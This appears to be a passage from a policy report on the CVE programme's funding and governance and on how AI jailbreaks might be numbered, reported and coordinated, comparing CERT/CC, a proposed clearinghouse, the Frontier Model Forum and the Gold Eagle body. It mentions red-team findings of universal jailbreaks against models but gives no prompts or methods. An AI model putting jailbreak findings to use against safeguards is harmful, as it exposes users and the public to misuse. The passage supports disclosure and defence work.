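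CISA extended the contract late that night, as Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports. Matt Hartman, then CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, later insisted there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". Even if true, that isn't very reassuring, because an administrative problem with one contract nearly halted a list used worldwide.

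The extension lasted only 11 months. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Its sources say the programme has moved from a discretionary item to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a member of the CVE Board, said the programme used to compete for whatever money was left over. The Board's minutes for 21 January 2026 record that funding would not run out in March and that planning extended "well beyond that timeframe".

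Nobody outside CISA and MITRE seems to know the terms of the contract. One Board member has repeatedly asked to see it, and MITRE has refused each time. CSO Online also reports that a freedom of information request went unanswered, and that the Board is largely advisory while MITRE has the final say over operations. The funding looks much safer than it did in 2025, but the Board, which is supposed to guide the programme, can't check how safe it is.

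Congress may put part of the arrangement into law. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) describes a measure that its backers hoped to attach to the 2027 defence bill. By August, CISA officials were warning against rules that would make the programme less adaptable (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Board members had voiced the same worry in January about an earlier draft from a congressional committee.

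A law would make it harder to drop CVE by accident, but it would also tie the programme more closely to one government. The officials' warning has some merit for AI flaws. The CVE Program changed its advice on imperfect detectors in August 2026 by revising its own rules. If a statute had fixed the definition of a vulnerability, that change would have required an act of Congress.

### Running several numbering systems at once

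The funding scare of April 2025 encouraged several alternatives. Members of the CVE Board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to reduce reliance on a single government sponsor, eSecurity Planet reported. The Foundation offered to run the existing list, so the numbers would have stayed the same. Once the funding improved, it began to reconsider its plans, and Allor questioned the need to fight over the existing program if the Foundation could work with it.

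The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched the EU Vulnerability Database, which has its own identifiers, but remains part of the CVE Program. CSO Online reports discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of a CVE number. According to one of its sources, some Europeans don't want to send technical data directly to a system that the US government funds. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from a group of technology companies called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, calls for more international cooperation.

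CIRCL, a response centre in Luxembourg, launched GCVE, which The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* describes as a decentralised approach. Organisations that join GCVE can assign numbers without waiting for a central body to allot them, so no single expired contract could stop them all. But with no central body, nobody is responsible for noticing when two organisations have numbered the same flaw.

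Both newer systems carry CVE numbers alongside their own, which limits the confusion. GCVE's pages on EchoLeak, for example, use Microsoft's CVE number. As a simpler precaution, the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers to hand out if MITRE stopped doing so.

These systems can coexist because CVE came first and everyone can use its numbers to match entries. AI flaws have no such common list. If the US, the EU and an industry group each started numbering jailbreaks, they would have to match entries between each pair of lists, as security companies did before CVE. They would also disagree more often about which entries matched, since people can divide jailbreaks in many ways. It would be easier to agree at the start on one public number for each jailbreak, even if several organisations kept their own records under that number.

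### The candidates for AI

| Candidate | Who could submit | Who would see entries | What would oblige developers to take part | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extended CVE Program | Anyone, starting with the CNA for the product | Everyone | Its rules bind CNAs, but no company has to become one | The US government for the centre, and CNAs for their own work |
| CERT/CC as coordinator | Anyone, even anonymously | The companies affected, then the public | Nothing, but it can publish without their consent | Mainly the US government |
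| The proposed clearinghouse | Users and researchers who pass an identity check | Affected developers and governments, with a general account for the public later | Nothing yet | Participating developers would fund the rewards |
| The Frontier Model Forum | Member firms | Member firms | The agreement they signed | Industry |
| A US government body | Depends on its design; Gold Eagle, the existing one, takes reports of software flaws | Officials, and the companies they choose to tell | Gold Eagle is voluntary, but the government has other powers | The US government |

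#### An extended CVE Program

The CVE Program has the numbering system, the software and the public's attention. CISA wants AI companies more closely involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Callahan's *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. But this work is about flaws that AI models find in other software. In August the CVE Board set up a small group to look at scope, duplicates and credit for such findings, and reaffirmed that the pilot for AI companies stays within the existing rules.

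An outside research group could apply to become a CNA for the flaws it discovers. Tenable numbered the flaw in Windsurf this way. But a research CNA may number only flaws that no other CNA's scope covers, so it would have to give OpenAI the first chance to number a flaw in ChatGPT. As more AI developers become CNAs for their own products, outside groups will be able to number fewer flaws on their own.

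In a response to NIST's request on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute, Leiserson and colleagues propose rebuilding the CVE system through four structural changes, because AI-driven threats are outpacing the usual ways of managing vulnerabilities. Besides speeding up the handling of software flaws, any reform meant to help with jailbreaks would have to settle whether they are in scope and give someone other than the developer enough access to judge a dispute.

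#### CERT/CC

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has relayed reports of flaws between the people who find them and the companies affected since 1988. It helps those companies fix a flaw during a limited period of secrecy, then publishes an advisory, which no company can delay indefinitely. CERT/CC accepts reports about any maker's product, and it has already assigned one of its own numbers to a flaw in gradient descent, a method nobody owns.

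CERT/CC also helped design FLARE-AI, which can send it reports. But Longpre and colleagues found that AI researchers were less aware than software security experts of coordinators such as CERT/CC. CERT/CC's form accepts vulnerabilities rather than all AI flaws, so its staff would also have to decide whether a jailbreak qualifies.

CERT/CC's main leverage over a company that is slow to fix a flaw is the threat to publish it. This works less well for jailbreaks, since a developer can guess that CERT/CC won't publish a dangerous prompt. CERT/CC could still announce that a jailbreak exists, how often it worked and how long the developer has known about it. That might embarrass a company that advertises its safeguards enough to make it act.

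The more immediate problem is staff. CERT/CC's reporting platform, VINCE, now takes in reports for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the US government launched in July 2026. Katie Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of that size. She fears that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Jailbreaks would add to the queue, and testing them takes skills that software analysts may not have.

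#### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a new independent organisation, modelled on CERT/CC but devoted to AI models. It would have four functions:

1. **Take in reports.** Users and researchers could submit jailbreaks of released models all year round, after an identity check and under a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. **Grade them.** The organisation would apply one severity scale, written with input from all the leading developers, and would ask outside specialists to check the most worrying outputs.
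3. **Coordinate repair and disclosure.** It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give them a reasonable period to respond, and help developers share defences, such as data for training classifiers.
4. **Reward, credit and report.** When the secrecy period ended, it would help finders publish, pay them from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long repairs took.

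Assigning numbers isn't on the list, but it would be a small addition. An organisation that held the full prompts for many companies' models could compare new reports with old ones, which neither AVID nor any single developer can do well. This arrangement would also reduce the conflict of interest, since developers would no longer grade reports about their own models.

Some conflict of interest would remain, because the developers would help write the scale and pay the rewards. A company that disliked its published figures could stop contributing. The figures would also need careful interpretation, since a popular model might have more reported jailbreaks simply because more people tested it. The identity check might deter finders who worry that they broke a developer's usage rules, though they could still report anonymously to CERT/CC.

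The proposal leaves open who would pay for the staff. An ordinary CVE number costs little partly because CNAs do the work of assigning it and often accept the requester's claims without checking them. If an AI authority left that work to developers, the conflict of interest would return. If it did the work itself, it would have to pay specialists to reproduce each jailbreak, compare it with earlier ones and test it again after updates. Grants or fees set several years in advance would make the authority more independent than yearly contributions would, but nobody has yet offered such funding.

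#### The Frontier Model Forum

Some developers can already exchange jailbreaks under the agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. *The AI Security Landscape*, congressional testimony by the Forum's executive director, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek aren't among them, although SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test.

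The agreement avoids one problem with public catalogues, because a member can privately share a working prompt with companies that might need to fix the same weakness. But someone outside the Forum who finds a weakness depends on a member to pass the report on, and customers learn nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, which outsiders can't currently tell.

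#### A government body

Gold Eagle is the closest thing the US government has to an AI clearinghouse, but it uses AI to handle flaws in ordinary software. President Trump created it by executive order in June 2026, and the Treasury leads it. Its partners include CISA and the Department of War (White House, 2026). AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily (Inside Privacy, *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*).

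GOLD EAGLE's first months suggest that a government register of jailbreaks would have to keep its reports confidential. Moussouris called a central store of unfixed flaws a "bug jackpot" for hackers. In July, the law firm K&L Gates wrote in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the administration hadn't explained how it would keep reports confidential. An official told The Record that staff were building a way to distribute findings without leaks.

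K&L Gates also advised companies to consider whether regulators might use what they share. AI developers have reason to worry about this, since the government's response to Amazon's finding in June took two of Anthropic's models offline. A developer that expected the same treatment might not disclose the next jailbreak of its model. The Center for a New American Security's plan to tie the response to a jailbreak's rating might reduce that fear if developers knew the rules in advance.

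However, only a government can compel a developer to cooperate. It could order SpaceXAI to answer a report, which neither CERT/CC nor the Forum can do.

### Must developers share what they know?

Most existing reporting duties concern harm that has already happened. Longpre and colleagues cite Article 73 of the EU's AI Act as an early move towards mandatory reporting. It covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, so it would not normally apply to a jailbreak that a tester reports before anyone misuses it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, similarly requires developers to report events such as catastrophic harm or loss of control, not jailbreaks as such. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability is disputed.

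More state laws may follow. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), a post on the disclose.io blog, looks at ten bills that regulate developers of advanced AI. Michigan's HB 4668, for example, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". None of the bills gives legal protection to researchers who use AI in security work. If a law made developers record jailbreaks but left the people who find them exposed to legal threats, the register might have few entries.

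Liability also affects what developers will write down. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the episode as evidence that companies worry about lawsuits.

A narrower duty might be easier to meet. A law could require a developer to acknowledge a jailbreak report within a few days, send it to the chosen authority and later say whether it had changed anything in response. The developer wouldn't have to concede that the jailbreak was a vulnerability, and the prompt could stay in a restricted file. The authority would still need money to check what developers told it.
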